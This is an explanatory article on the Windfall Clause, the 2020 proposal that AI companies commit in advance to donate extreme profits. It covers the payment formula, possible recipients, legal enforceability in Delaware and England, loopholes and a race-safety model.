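# The Windfall Clause: the 2020 proposal that AI companies pledge to share extreme profits, and what became of it

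## Where the idea came from and how the pledge would work (2014 to 2020)

The Windfall Clause is a proposed contract in which a company developing artificial intelligence promises to donate part of its profits if they ever become enormous. The company signs early, while nobody expects it to earn that much, and pays little or nothing unless it does. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) set the threshold for "windfall profits" at roughly 1% of gross world product (GWP), the total value of what the world economy produces in a year, and counted profits before income tax. GWP in 2018 was about $86 trillion, so the threshold would have been about $860 billion. Saudi Aramco, the state oil company that earned more than any other firm that year, made about $111 billion.

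The pledge therefore concerns a situation that has never occurred, which the authors called unlikely but not implausible. They offered the Clause as a draft for discussion and wrote that they were "not very confident" that anyone should adopt it.

### Origins

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, then director of Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, named the idea in *Superintelligence* (2014), a book about machines far more capable than people. He proposed a "common good principle" that developers should build such machines "only for the benefit of all of humanity" and in line with widely shared ethical ideals. He thought firms could follow this principle and still make money. A firm could adopt a "windfall clause", under which its shareholders would keep all profits up to a very high ceiling, perhaps a trillion dollars a year, and all of humanity would share the rest.

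The suggestion then went undeveloped for about four years. Researchers at the institute liked it but worried that it might be illegal. A company's directors have fiduciary duties, which legally require them to manage the company in its owners' interest, and a promise to give away future profits seems to conflict with that. Cullen O'Keefe arrived as an intern in the summer of 2018 and took on the legal question. He concluded that a company could lawfully make the promise and, as he said in the Future of Life Institute's podcast interview *Distributing the Benefits of AI via the Windfall Clause with Cullen O'Keefe* (2020), "ran away with it from there".

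In June 2019 O'Keefe presented the project at a conference of the effective altruism movement, whose members try to work out how to do the most good with limited money. By then he and his colleagues had pitched the idea informally at a few places and heard generally positive reactions, but they had not held formal talks with any company.

The full report followed in January 2020. O'Keefe wrote it with Peter Cihon, Ben Garfinkel, Carrick Flynn, Jade Leung and Allan Dafoe at the Centre for the Governance of AI, then part of Bostrom's institute. The same six people wrote a short conference version (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019), in which they said they wanted to stimulate debate and did not claim to have a "bullet-proof solution".

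The Open Philanthropy Project, the European Research Council, the Future of Life Institute, the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative and OpenAI funded the work. O'Keefe, the lead author, had also joined OpenAI's staff by the time the report came out, according to an endnote. OpenAI was itself a likely signatory, as one of the few companies with a realistic interest in such a pledge, and in 2019 it had adopted its own limit on what investors could earn.

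### What the authors feared

O'Keefe and colleagues' first concern was that AI would leave many people without work. Earlier machines took over particular tasks, and employers then found new uses for human labour. They thought AI might break this pattern, because a system able to do almost any task more cheaply than a person competes with labour in general. People could then become unemployable through no fault of their own. The outcome depends largely on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily firms can swap human work for automated work. If it is below one, people and machines complement each other and wages rise as automation spreads, but if it is above one, the share of income that goes to wages falls.

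Economists did not agree that mass unemployment was coming. In a 2017 survey cited in the report, 28% of them agreed that robots and AI were likely to raise long-term unemployment substantially in rich countries if labour institutions and job training stayed as they were. *The Windfall Clause* argued that a "nontrivial probability" of lasting unemployment was enough to justify the pledge, just as a small chance of fire is enough to justify fire insurance.

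They also feared that, even if everyone kept a job, shareholders in a handful of firms might collect most of what AI adds to the economy. Automation tends to move income from wages to the owners of capital, and few people own much capital. The market for AI may also favour one or two very large sellers, since an AI system costs a great deal to build and little to copy. A system that can apply lessons from one field to another would strengthen this tendency, because a company with data from many fields would have an advantage. But they wrote that if skills transfer badly between fields, each industry might end up with its own monopoly and no single firm would dominate the world.

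The leading AI firms are based in a few countries, whose governments would collect the taxes. Poorer countries have often grown by offering cheap labour to manufacturers, and automation could end that route to growth. "The Windfall Clause" therefore called for a pledge that would benefit people worldwide.

They also wanted companies to make the pledge *ex ante*, before any firm has a serious prospect of windfall profits. A company that already expects such profits has far more to lose by signing. Negotiations about who gets what should also go better while nobody is yet much richer than everyone else, and people who know they will receive a share have less reason to support drastic measures later.

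### Why a firm might agree

Signing would be voluntary, so *The Windfall Clause* offered reasons a company might want to, drawn from the existing literature on corporate giving. A pledge could win goodwill among customers. It could also help with recruitment, which mattered in a field where a small number of researchers commanded very high pay and where staff at Google and Microsoft had already protested against military and immigration contracts. The paper cited a study in which firms with a strong reputation for social responsibility paid 38% lower wages than firms with a poor one. But that figure describes an association across firms with established reputations, and a promise about profits that may never arrive is a much weaker basis for a reputation.

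The political argument fits AI more closely. A company with profits on this scale would attract heavy taxes, hostile regulation or seizure. Promising in advance to share the money could soften that response at home. Abroad, a host government that tried to nationalise the firm would anger the other countries due to receive a share.

The cost of the pledge looks small when a firm signs, because the firm will probably never have to pay. In the Future of Life Institute interview, O'Keefe added that whether managers personally like the idea and whether employees press for it might matter more than the standard list of influences.

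### The windfall function

The central part of the contract is the windfall function, the formula that calculates how much a firm owes based on its profits. O'Keefe and colleagues first listed six things a good formula should do.

- Transparency: outsiders can easily check what the firm owes. Clear terms prevent disputes, and courts enforce them more readily.
- Scale-sensitivity: the obligation depends on the size of the world economy at the time. A profit that looks astonishing today might look ordinary in a much richer world.
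- Adequacy: the payments are large enough to make a real difference to the problems that motivate the pledge.
- Pre-windfall commitment: the firm pays small sums as it approaches windfall profits. These early payments give everyone practice, and they make it harder for the firm to argue later that it never meant to be bound.
- Incentive alignment: the firm is always better off earning more.
- Competitiveness: the firm can still invest and hold its own against rivals that did not sign.

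Adequacy conflicts with competitiveness because a firm cannot reinvest the money it gives to the public. *The Windfall Clause* addresses this conflict with a set of brackets like those of an income tax, presented as an illustration that would probably change in a final version.

| Profits as a share of GWP | The same range in the 2018 economy | Share owed on profits within the range |
|---|---|---|
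| 0% to 0.1% | up to $86 billion | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | $86 billion to $858 billion | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | $858 billion to $8.6 trillion | 20% |
| above 10% | above $8.6 trillion | 50% |

Each rate applies only to the slice of profit inside its own bracket. Write *p* for the firm's profits as a percentage of GWP. The amount owed, also as a percentage of GWP, is then:

- nothing, if *p* is 0.1 or less;
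- 0.01 × (*p* − 0.1), if *p* lies between 0.1 and 1;
- 0.009 + 0.2 × (*p* − 1), if *p* lies between 1 and 10;
- 1.809 + 0.5 × (*p* − 10), if *p* is above 10.

A firm whose profits equal 2% of GWP would owe nothing on the first 0.1%, one hundredth of the next 0.9% (0.009% of GWP), and a fifth of the remaining 1% (0.2% of GWP). The total is 0.209% of GWP, a little over a tenth of the firm's profits.

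"The Windfall Clause" also gives an example in dollars, of a hypothetical firm earning $5 trillion in 2060. AI researchers in one survey expected machines to outperform people at every task by about that year. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, projected a gross world product of $268 trillion for 2060, in 2010 dollars.

1. The first 0.1% of GWP is $268 billion, and the firm owes nothing on it.
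2. The second bracket runs up to 1% of GWP, which is $2.68 trillion. It holds $2.412 trillion of the firm's profit, and 1% of that is $24.12 billion.
3. The remaining $2.32 trillion falls in the third bracket, and 20% of that is $464 billion.

The firm owes $488.12 billion for the year, just under 10% of its profits. For comparison, Americans gave about $428 billion to charity in 2018.

This result is sensitive to the forecast. The authors acknowledged that the OECD's figure might leave out the effect of advanced AI, but set the problem aside for simplicity. Suppose AI doubles the world economy to $536 trillion while the firm still earns $5 trillion. Its profits would be 0.93% of GWP, which keeps it in the 1% bracket, and it would owe about $45 billion, less than a tenth of the earlier sum. This is the intended effect of scale-sensitivity, but it also means that a very rich firm could owe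 rather little if the technology enriches the whole world.

Marginal brackets prevent a sudden jump in the total a firm owes. Without them, a firm whose profits reached 1% of GWP might owe 20% of all its profits. In a world economy of $100 trillion, a firm earning just under $1 trillion would pay about $9 billion under the lower rate and keep $991 billion. One more dollar of profit would raise its bill to $200 billion and leave it with $800 billion. It would have to earn nearly $1.24 trillion to be as well off as before, so it would have a strong incentive to keep reported profits just under the threshold. With marginal brackets, the firm would owe only 20 cents on the dollar that crosses the threshold, although *The Windfall Clause* concedes that the rate itself still jumps there.

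Because the obligation rises gradually, it is small at the threshold itself. A firm earning exactly 1% of GWP owes 0.9% of its profits, roughly what a typical large American company in the Fortune 500 already gives away. The share rises to about 18% of profits for a firm earning 10% of GWP. "The Windfall Clause" compares the 20% rate to a second layer of corporate tax, since the American federal rate is 21%. It describes a firm reaching the top bracket as hard to imagine, because with a profit margin of 20%, the firm would have to take in half of all the revenue in the world.

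"The Windfall Clause" reports finding no company in history that had reached the third bracket. Aramco's 2018 profits came to 0.129% of GWP, so it would have owed about $250 million under these rates. Apple, the most profitable technology company, made about $60 billion and would have owed nothing. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced technology, likewise says that even the most profitable company is several hundred billion dollars short of 1% of GWP.

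### Other ways to write the formula

Profits are hard to measure because a firm can lower them by spending more or assign them to a subsidiary that never signed the pledge. O'Keefe and colleagues wanted accounts that cover a signatory together with its subsidiaries, so that moving profits around the group would not reduce what it owes. They also considered tying the pledge to market capitalisation, the total value of a firm's shares, which is harder to manipulate downward because managers rarely want to lower their own share price. However, investors may value a firm very highly before it earns anything, and it could then owe money it does not have. O'Keefe told the Future of Life Institute that he increasingly thought a market-value trigger might be the right choice.

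A firm could also pay in shares. On reaching the threshold, it would issue new stock to a nonprofit, which would collect part of all future profits at the expense of existing shareholders. It could do this with contingent convertible bonds, debt that turns into stock when a stated event happens, in this case a windfall. The authors hoped this would also help signatories raise money, because a firm could sell new investors a class of shares whose claim on windfall profits came ahead of the nonprofit's.

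Larks, a commenter who had spent five years as an equity analyst, doubted this in the discussion under *FHI Report*, the forum post that announced the proposal. A company that owes $1 billion in cash can raise it by selling $1 billion of stock, and a company that owes stock can use cash to buy the same amount back, so switching between the two changes little. Larks argued that exempting new investors altogether would make a real difference but would also create a loophole, because a start-up could sell exempt shares round after round until the pledge covered about 1% of the company. The post's author replied that later feedback favoured a different design, in which the firm issues shares of very low rank and little value on the day it signs and places them in trust, giving the beneficiaries a stake from the start.

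Another variant caps what each share can pay out and sends the excess to the public, much as OpenAI's 2019 structure did. This deals more directly with the problem of a few people becoming extremely rich, but shareholders who reach the cap have nothing further to gain. The authors also raised the possibility of letting firms that are more likely to succeed pledge less, since the same pledge has a higher expected cost for them. They left open how the formula should treat taxes a signatory already pays.

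### Who would receive the money

The other party to the contract is the distributor, which receives the payments and spends them or passes them on. O'Keefe and colleagues wanted a distributor that does a lot of good per dollar, resists corruption, gives ordinary people some say and keeps the firms willing to take part. They sketched three possible distributors.

Experts in fields such as public health, economics and psychology would manage the Global Wellbeing Windfall Fund and make grants to whatever improves human welfare most per dollar. Most of the sketch consists of precautions against capture. Several managers would have to approve each grant, they would come from different countries and vote anonymously, and none could approve a grant that mainly benefits their own nation. An outside party would have a contractual right to sue managers who strayed from the mission, because under American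 law state attorneys general are usually the only people who can, and they have little incentive to do so. The sketch gives no rule for who appoints the managers.

The Windfall Trust would make every living person, or perhaps every adult, an equal beneficiary. Trustees would control the money, and beneficiaries could hold them to the usual legal duties of a trustee. O'Keefe worked on this idea with Anthony Aguirre and Jared Brown of the Future of Life Institute. He suggested splitting the trust into smaller ones of perhaps 100,000 people each, or 80,000 trusts for eight billion people. Divided among eight billion people, the $488.12 billion in the worked example comes to about $61 each per year, which would be meaningful for the very poorest but would not replace a lost wage.

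The AI for Good Fund would spend the money on using AI to meet the United Nations' Sustainable Development Goals, which include targets on poverty, hunger and health. Specialised teams, or "pods", would do the work, and an oversight body would create, fund and close them. National governments, AI firms, development experts and elected representatives might share the seats on its board. Of the three sketches, this one gives the companies the most direct influence.

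The authors did not choose among these and thought that a final version might combine them. They also did not settle whether money should go to countries in equal shares, by population or by need. They rejected relying solely on a universal basic income, a regular cash payment to everyone. GiveWell, an organisation that evaluates charities, had found malaria prevention and deworming more cost-effective than cash grants, and cash payments also do little to fund things that everybody uses but nobody wants to pay for. The largest omission was public control over the technology, since all of these arrangements share out only the income from advanced AI. The authors acknowledged this objection and deliberately left the question of control to others.

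### Precedents

The authors could point to precedents for parts of the design. Bill and Melinda Gates and Warren Buffett launched the Giving Pledge, in which billionaires promise to donate more than half of their wealth, but the promise is not legally binding. Norway's oil fund, worth over $1 trillion when the report appeared, saves a national windfall for later generations, though it belongs to the state and serves its citizens. In 2004 Google announced that it would commit about 1% of its equity and profits to its charitable foundation.

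The oddest case is Union Minière du Haut-Katanga, a company in the Belgian Congo that made so much money from uranium during the development of the atomic bomb that it feared criticism and nationalisation. In 1946, it offered the colonial government 100 million Belgian francs for social welfare, worth between $22 million and $109 million in 2015 money. The governor declined because accepting would have drawn attention to how much the company was making. Union Minière had waited to make the offer until its profits were embarrassing, so the gift depended on both sides still wanting it at that stage.

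The closest match in timing and legal force is the Founders Pledge, in which technology entrepreneurs bind themselves in advance to donate part of what they earn from selling their companies. Those founders are promising their own money, but a corporation's directors would be promising their shareholders' money, the difficulty that had kept Bostrom's suggestion from being pursued.

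## The legal case and the problem of enforcement (2020 to 2023)

O'Keefe and colleagues argued that directors may lawfully make such a promise, relying mainly on the law of Delaware, where more major American corporations are incorporated than in any other state.

### Why directors may sign

Delaware allows every corporation to give money to charity or for the public welfare. Directors must use that power in the company's interest, but the benefit to the company can be as vague as goodwill. Under the business judgment rule, courts defer to decisions that directors make on good information and without a personal stake. O'Keefe and colleagues found that no American court had struck down a corporate gift in the handful of modern challenges. Courts had even tolerated gifts to managers' "pet charities", although they would probably withhold the rule's protection from a manager who worked for the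 recipient.

Delaware courts also require gifts to be reasonable, and they use the federal tax code as a guide. The code lets a corporation deduct gifts of up to 10% of its taxable income. The paper identifies only one Delaware case on the point, *Sullivan v. Hammer*, a shareholder suit whose proposed settlement included corporate donations to a museum. The parties disagreed over whether the gift was 7% of the company's net income or between 15% and 17%. The Court of Chancery, which hears the state's corporate disputes, approved the gift as "within the range of reasonableness" without deciding between the figures, and Delaware's supreme court upheld the decision. The case is weak support because the Chancery opinion is unpublished and a judge can approve a settlement without ruling on whether the disputed act was lawful.

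Under the illustrative brackets, a windfall payment would exceed the 10% guide once a firm's profits passed about 1.9% of GWP, and it would reach 17% of profits at about 6.4% of GWP. O'Keefe and colleagues answered that a court should judge the promise by its expected cost on the day the directors made it. That cost is the payment multiplied by the chance of ever owing it, then discounted because the payment lies far in the future. The business judgment rule exists partly to stop courts from judging decisions in hindsight, because directors who feared that would turn down risks that are good for shareholders on average.

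They compared the pledge with stock options, which give an employee the right to buy shares later at a set price. In 2005 Facebook, valued at only $100 million earlier that year, granted a large block of options to its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. When he exercised them in 2012 and 2013, they brought him more than $5.3 billion before tax. The grant was probably reasonable in 2005, when nobody could count on such growth, even though $5.3 billion would be absurd pay at a $100 million company.

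In *England & Wales & Windfalls*, a study of English law that he was writing as a law student in early 2022, John Bridge pointed out that options give an executive a reason to raise the share price, while a promise to donate does not. Shareholders therefore get something in return for options even if the payout turns out to be enormous, but directors need other reasons to promise donations, such as goodwill or lower political risk. The Facebook example supports judging the pledge at the date of signing, but it does not show that the company gets enough in return.

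### The expected cost

To show how small the cost could be, O'Keefe and colleagues went back to their hypothetical firm that earns $5 trillion in 2060 and owes $488.12 billion. They supposed that in 2019 a company had a 1% chance of becoming that firm, and that it would then owe the same sum every year forever. They discounted at 10% a year, roughly what internet software firms pay for capital. To do this they multiplied by 0.9 for each of the 41 years until 2060 and for every year after it:

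$488.12 billion × 0.9⁴¹ ÷ (1 − 0.9) = $64.9 billion

One percent of that is $649 million. The largest corporate cash donor of 2015, the drug company Gilead Sciences, gave $414 million in the same 2010 dollars.

The calculation contains a small error. It uses 90 cents as the present value of a dollar due next year, but at a 10% discount rate the correct value is 1/1.1 dollars, or about 91 cents. Over four decades the difference compounds, and the corrected cost is about $1.08 billion, which a large technology company could still afford. The assumptions about timing and probability affect the estimate far more.

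| Years until the windfall | Chance of a windfall | Yearly factor | Expected cost at signing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 41 | 1% | 0.9 | $649 million |
| 41 | 1% | 1/1.1 | $1.08 billion |
| 10 | 1% | 0.9 | $17 billion |
| 10 | 10% | 0.9 | $170 billion |

The last figure is more than Saudi Aramco earned in 2018, so directors could hardly describe it as a modest gift whose cost the company would recover through goodwill.

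The legal argument therefore gets weaker as a windfall becomes more likely. O'Keefe and colleagues accepted that signing could breach the directors' duties if windfall profits were imminent. A firm that signed early would keep its protection, because the test applies to the circumstances on the day of signing. But a company that already has a realistic path to a windfall has the weakest legal grounds for making a pledge, even though its pledge would be worth the most to everyone else.

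### Why the promise would bind

A contract normally requires consideration, meaning that each side gives something of value. The Clause would be an ordinary contract if the distributor agreed to publicise the firm's giving or set up charitable programmes. If the distributor gives nothing, O'Keefe and colleagues rely on promissory estoppel, a doctrine under which courts enforce a promise because someone reasonably acted on it and breaking it would be unjust.

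The *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, an influential summary of American contract law, is even more favourable to charities because it does not require them to prove that they relied on a pledge. In one of its examples, a donor promises a university $100,000 in five instalments and dies after paying two, and the promise binds the estate. California and New York, however, require that somebody has acted on the promise. The authors thought that setting up a distributor, or persuading another firm to sign, would meet this requirement.

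A shareholder who waited until the first big payment fell due before asking a court to stop it would probably be too late. Delaware judges usually allow three years for a claim that directors breached their duties, counted from the act itself, even if the shareholder didn't know about it. In *Kahn v. Seaboard*, the plaintiffs sued in 1990 over a 1986 contract that chartered seven ships for ten years. They argued that the wrong continued as long as the company kept performing the contract. The court said that any wrong took place when the company entered into the contract, and that the payments due under it were "legal obligations, not wrongs". Shareholders would thus have three years from signing to challenge a Clause, and if the firm signed early, the Clause's expected cost would still be low throughout that time.

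A shareholder who sued in time would also have to overcome the distributor's contract rights. Before a Delaware court issues an injunction (an order forbidding an act), it weighs the harm to everyone affected. O'Keefe and colleagues thought it very unlikely that a court would cancel the contract rights of an innocent third party. When shareholders challenged the merger of two energy companies, El Paso and Kinder Morgan, the court found that they would probably win on the merits and, without an injunction, suffer irreparable harm. It still refused the injunction because the order they wanted would have held Kinder Morgan to a bargain it never made.

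The court did override a contract in the *Revlon* takeover case, where it blocked a friendly bidder's option to buy some of the company's assets. But it saw that bidder as part of a plan to shut out a rival. A distributor that stays independent of the managers who sign would be in a better position than that bidder. The authors added that judges might be more willing than usual to depart from precedent because the contract is so novel.

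Their treatment of China is much more tentative. None of them was an expert in Chinese law, and they called the analysis "preliminary and cursory". They noted that Article 5 of China's Company Law calls on companies to "bear social responsibilities", that the Charity Law provides tax deductions for corporate gifts, and that some local governments reward donors with points towards a certificate of social responsibility. But Article 5 is an aspiration that courts do not enforce, and official campaigns have focused more on legal compliance and the environment than on giving. The researchers considered this a promising start, but did not examine the harder question of whether a Chinese court would hold a company to a pledge of this size.

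### Ways out of the contract

The Delaware doctrines protect the pledge from disgruntled shareholders, but they do less to stop the firm itself from breaking it. A firm that owed hundreds of billions of dollars would have a strong motive to do so.

Counting the whole group's profits stops a firm from hiding them in a subsidiary, and O'Keefe and colleagues would also bind the parent company. They added that shifting profits to escape the Clause might defraud a creditor or breach the duty to perform contracts in good faith. A firm might also pay out its profits as dividends before the distributor collects. Delaware permits dividends only from a company's surplus, and a binding debt to the distributor would reduce that surplus because it is a liability.

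They answer a third manoeuvre, selling the technology to a company that never signed, with an argument about incentives. Suppose the technology is worth $3 trillion to the firm and, for simplicity, that the Clause takes two thirds of that. Shareholders keep $1 trillion if the firm holds on to the technology. If the firm sells it for $2.4 trillion, the price counts as profit, the Clause takes two thirds, and shareholders keep only $800 billion. The firm should therefore refuse any offer below $3 trillion, and at that price the distributor loses nothing.

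This works if the price reflects the technology's value and the shareholders have no stake in the buyer. Will Greenman, who commented on Bridge's work, described a sale that meets neither condition. A well-informed shareholder believes that one business unit has a 30% chance of producing a windfall, but few others know or agree. The shareholder pushes the firm to sell the unit to a second company for stock in that company, then distribute the stock to the firm's own shareholders as a dividend. The shareholders lose little from a low price because they now own part of the buyer. To recover its loss, the distributor might have to convince a judge that a single business unit would soon be worth more than 1% of world output.

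Bridge described another way a firm could avoid paying. It could transfer its intellectual property to a separate entity with the same owners, then license it back for a fee so high that its own profits vanish. He recommended that the contract include a general duty of good faith and specific prohibitions, such as a ban on transferring key technology without notifying the distributor. American law implies a duty of good faith in contracts, but English judges have been hostile to the idea. In a 2013 case, the Court of Appeal read an express good-faith clause so narrowly that it covered only two areas of the contract.

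### A trillion-dollar search for loopholes

Jan Leike, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2020 that nobody could anticipate all such manoeuvres. O'Keefe himself posted the critique in August 2022, with Leike's permission, as *Jan Leike: On the windfall clause*. Leike imagined a firm that makes $11 trillion in a year. He wrote that the firm could rationally spend up to $10 trillion on lawyers to escape the Clause for that year alone. The contract's drafters, however, must work long before any windfall and on an ordinary budget. Even if they had $10 million, the firm could outspend them a million to one.

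Leike looked for legal battles anywhere near as lopsided. American states spent more than $8 billion on legal fees in their case against the tobacco companies, which ended in a $206 billion settlement. For a ratio of a million to one, the companies would have had to spend less than $8,000 on their defense. In the "McLibel" case, McDonald's spent several million dollars suing two activists who had about £30,000 and no lawyers of their own, which was still a ratio of less than a thousand to one. Leike concluded that no legal system had ever faced a mismatch on the scale he described, so there was no evidence that one would withstand it.

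He said that his numbers were made up, and they are too high for the illustrative brackets. In the 2018 economy, a firm earning $11 trillion would owe about $2.8 trillion and would have no reason to spend more than that to avoid paying. But the $488 billion owed in the 2060 example is still almost 49,000 times a $10 million drafting budget.

A better objection is that the distributor would have more money available than the drafting budget. Richard Ngo's caveat, in a footnote to the post, is that the beneficiaries would also have reason to spend trillions defending their claim, if they could raise the money. Commenters added that extra spending on lawyers eventually stops helping, and that governments in such a rich world might have the means and motive to step in.

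O'Keefe agreed with much of this but was "not very sold" on the critique. He thought the worst arrangement would require huge numbers of people to sue separately. He preferred one recipient, or a few, with enough at stake to pay for a lawsuit, and he wanted the firm to cover the legal costs of anyone enforcing the Clause. He also wanted to borrow standard terms from loan agreements, which control how a debtor keeps its accounts, where it is legally based and whom it must compensate for losses. His "gold standard" was to turn the right to payment into a security that investors could buy and sell. Its wealthy owners would have a direct interest in collecting, but the public would receive whatever those investors paid instead of the windfall itself.

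Lawsuits also depend on working courts. O'Keefe and colleagues recognised that a firm with windfall profits would be among the most powerful actors in the world and might bribe or threaten judges and lawmakers. They suggested choosing a stable jurisdiction and giving the distributor a stake in the firm and access to any AI that would help the firm in court. They did not think a contract could solve the problem. Bridge set the problem aside by assuming that the rule of law would survive, but noted that the British Parliament could pass a law declaring the agreement unlawful.

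### What a court could do about a breach

In *New Sequence—Towards a worldwide, watertight Windfall Clause*, Bridge introduced a series of forum posts meant to test the Clause in seven common-law jurisdictions outside the United States. He worried most that an English court could do too little for the distributor after a breach. The loss is easy to prove if a firm has already earned its windfall and refuses to pay, but harder to prove if the firm breaks the contract earlier, for instance by selling the technology before it makes much money.

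The usual remedy is damages. English courts compensate losses that were "not unlikely" when the parties signed, but award nothing for a chance that is "remote speculation". Bridge feared that judges would dismiss a windfall as speculation until it happened, and much of the evidence against that view would be in the firm's own files. Directors can justify signing the Clause only because a windfall is very unlikely, but that same low probability could prevent the distributor from recovering damages for an early breach.

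A court can also order specific performance, which means making the firm do what it promised. English judges do not grant this when money would be an adequate substitute, and the Clause is a promise to pay money. They also refuse it when the promise was a pure gift, or when it would force the firm to break a contract with a third party who acted in good faith. So selling the firm's technology to an innocent buyer can block the remedy. In Delaware, the distributor relies on the same concern for innocent third parties to defeat shareholders.

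Bridge concluded that a firm close to a windfall would usually do better to break its promise. Suppose it owes $488 billion and expects an 80% chance that a court will make it pay in full. By refusing, it lowers its expected bill to about $390 billion plus legal costs. Bridge acknowledged that this leaves out the consciences of the firm's leaders and the damage to its reputation. Any large debtor would face the same temptation, and lenders deal with it by making default expensive, so O'Keefe's loan-style terms are a sensible response.

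Bridge proposed several repairs:

- A panel of experts, named in the contract, would decide how likely a windfall had been and set the damages. But the firm would push for sceptics, and it would know more about its own prospects than they did.
- The contract would record both sides' agreement that a windfall is not remote speculation. Bridge thought a court would more likely than not strike this out as a penalty. It would also hand shareholders a written admission that the pledge might be expensive, which undermines the Delaware defence.
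- The distributor would give something in return, so that the agreement is not a pure gift.
- The contract would name specific performance as the main remedy. Courts would probably not consider themselves bound by this, but it might discourage a breach.
- The firm would pay in a special class of shares. English courts treat some shares as unique and are more willing to order a company to deliver them.

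The last repair looks the most useful, but it needs shareholders' support. The default English rules require three quarters of the votes to set aside existing shareholders' right to buy new shares first. This would not have been an obstacle for DeepMind, the leading British AI company, because Google's parent Alphabet owned all of it.

Bridge thought signing would almost certainly be lawful under English law, because courts overrule directors only for bad faith or for decisions that no reasonable director could have made. He saw a small risk that regulators would treat well-publicised adoption across the industry as an agreement to restrict competition, which would make the pledges void, so he advised signatories not to advertise them or urge rivals to join. That advice is hard to reconcile with the proposal, since public goodwill is a main reason to sign and publicity is one of the things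 the distributor could offer in exchange.

Bridge advised AI companies based outside England not to choose English law for the contract. He suggested that English companies consider foreign law too, perhaps that of Canada, where courts take a broader view of good faith. He wanted an experienced barrister to check his conclusions. Until someone solved the remedies problem, he thought, supporters should have much less confidence in the Clause. He had planned studies of India, Israel, Canada, Singapore, the British Virgin Islands and Ireland, but shelved the project in 2023 because of other research commitments.

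## Whether firms would sign and whether it would help (2020 to 2025)

Even a legally enforceable pledge achieves little if signing it ruins a company's chances of success, and O'Keefe and colleagues worried that it might. When several firms compete for windfall profits, those that have not signed can offer investors a higher return on new money. Capital would then flow to them, making the companies most willing to share less likely to win. O'Keefe and colleagues wrote that if the Clause could not avoid creating perverse incentives, it might not be worth pursuing.

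### Raising money under the pledge

They tentatively proposed paying the donees in nonvoting shares that rank behind new investors' preferred shares. The firm might have to amend its charter to create this new class of shares.

Larks, the former equity analyst who commented under *FHI Report*, thought the ranking was irrelevant. Seniority matters when a company fails and cannot pay everyone, but a failing company owes nothing under the Clause. Investors in AI worry about losing part of the gain to the donees if the company succeeds. An investment is worth the cash it will eventually pay, so a formula that takes a fixed part of that cash lowers its value, whatever the firm calls the shares.

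The answer therefore works only if new investors are exempt from the pledge, and then someone else has to bear the cost. Larks imagined a firm with 80 shares that signs and then sells 10 exempt ones. At the 50% rate, the pledge would then take at most 50% × 80/90, or 44.4%, of profits, which is a modest loss. But Larks warned that repeated exempt sales could shrink the original shares to 1% of the company. The distributor would then receive about $4.9 billion from a windfall that would otherwise have brought it $488 billion. The donees could keep the full amount only if the founders and early investors paid all of it, and they decide whether to sign.

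O'Keefe and colleagues thought the pledge would barely affect investment, because windfall profits are so unlikely that they make up very little of a firm's present value. This argument is less convincing for a start-up, whose investors may be paying mainly for a small chance of huge success. An endnote in their report cites research on how heavily venture capital depends on a few very large wins.

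Larks gave the example of a project that earns a 20% return before tax. After a 25% corporate tax and a 50% pledge, it would earn 5%, too little to attract investors. But the 50% rate applies only to profits above 10% of gross world product, and at the lower 20% rate the project would still earn 11%. The post's author conceded that the pledge would discourage some innovation, but thought its benefits probably outweighed this.

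### Which firms would sign

O'Keefe and colleagues argued that, without the Clause, a windfall might provoke taxes or seizure that could cost a firm more than the Clause would. They also argued that signing would earn a firm goodwill decades before it had to pay anything.

Haydn Belfield, an early critic, feared that signing would look like a boast, because it implies that the company has a realistic chance of becoming enormous. The authors replied that it is more reasonable to take a signature as evidence that the firm does not expect a windfall soon. Directors have to serve their shareholders, so they should be less willing to sign the closer a windfall seems.

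This answers Belfield but creates a selection problem, because the companies most likely to owe money have the most reason to refuse. In the proposal's worked example, the pledge would cost a firm certain to owe it $64.9 billion in present value. Suppose signing would bring each of two companies $1 billion in goodwill. A company with a 1% chance of the windfall would expect to pay $649 million and would sign, while one with a 10% chance would expect to pay $6.49 billion and would refuse.

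Managers might still sign because they believe in the pledge. Firms might also sign before anyone can tell which of them is ahead, which is why O'Keefe and colleagues called the project time-sensitive.

### A model of the race

In *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), Bova, Müller and Harack proposed a different reason to sign. They argued that sharing the prize could make the race to build advanced AI safer for everyone in it. They extended a 2016 model by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman.

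Each firm in the model has a capability, between 0 and a maximum μ, that measures how fast it could build transformative AI without precautions. It chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Precautions slow it down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability of avoiding disaster. A disaster leaves every firm with nothing. Otherwise the winner receives 1 and each loser receives 1 − *e*. The term *e*, or "enmity", measures how much firms mind a rival winning, and at *e* = 1 losing is as bad as a disaster.

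Suppose the firms know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead of the runner-up by Δ. The runner-up can overtake only by choosing a safety level more than Δ below the leader's. The leader therefore chooses the highest safety level at which overtaking is not worthwhile for the runner-up, which is Δ/*e*, or full safety if its lead is at least *e*. Races are most dangerous when the firms are close in capability and hostile to each other.

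With a Windfall Clause, the winner gives away a share τ of the prize. A second number, *d*, measures how much firms mind the money going to the chosen causes, from 0 (as good as having the prize themselves) to 1 (as bad as a disaster). The payoffs without a disaster become:

- 1 − τ*d* for the winner;
- (1 − τ)(1 − *e*) + τ(1 − *d*) for each loser.

A losing firm gains from the pledge if it would rather see the money go to those causes than to its rival. The pledge has the same effect on safety as multiplying *e* by (1 − τ)/(1 − τ*d*).

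The following illustration uses invented numbers: a lead of 0.2, enmity of 0.5, a pledge of half the prize, and *d* = 0.2.

| | No pledge | Half the prize pledged |
|---|---|---|
| Winner's payoff without a disaster | 1 | 0.9 |
| Loser's payoff without a disaster | 0.5 | 0.65 |
| Chance of avoiding disaster | 40% | 72% |
| Leader's expected payoff | 0.40 | 0.65 |
| Runner-up's expected payoff | 0.20 | 0.47 |

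The difference between winning and losing falls from 0.5 to 0.25, so the runner-up has less to gain by cutting corners and the leader can take more precautions. The leader's prize is worth a tenth less, but the leader is much more likely to survive to collect it.

The size of the pledge matters a great deal. Under O'Keefe and colleagues' brackets, the hypothetical firm of 2060 would give away about 10% of its profits, and in this illustration a pledge of that size raises the chance of avoiding disaster only from 40% to 44%.

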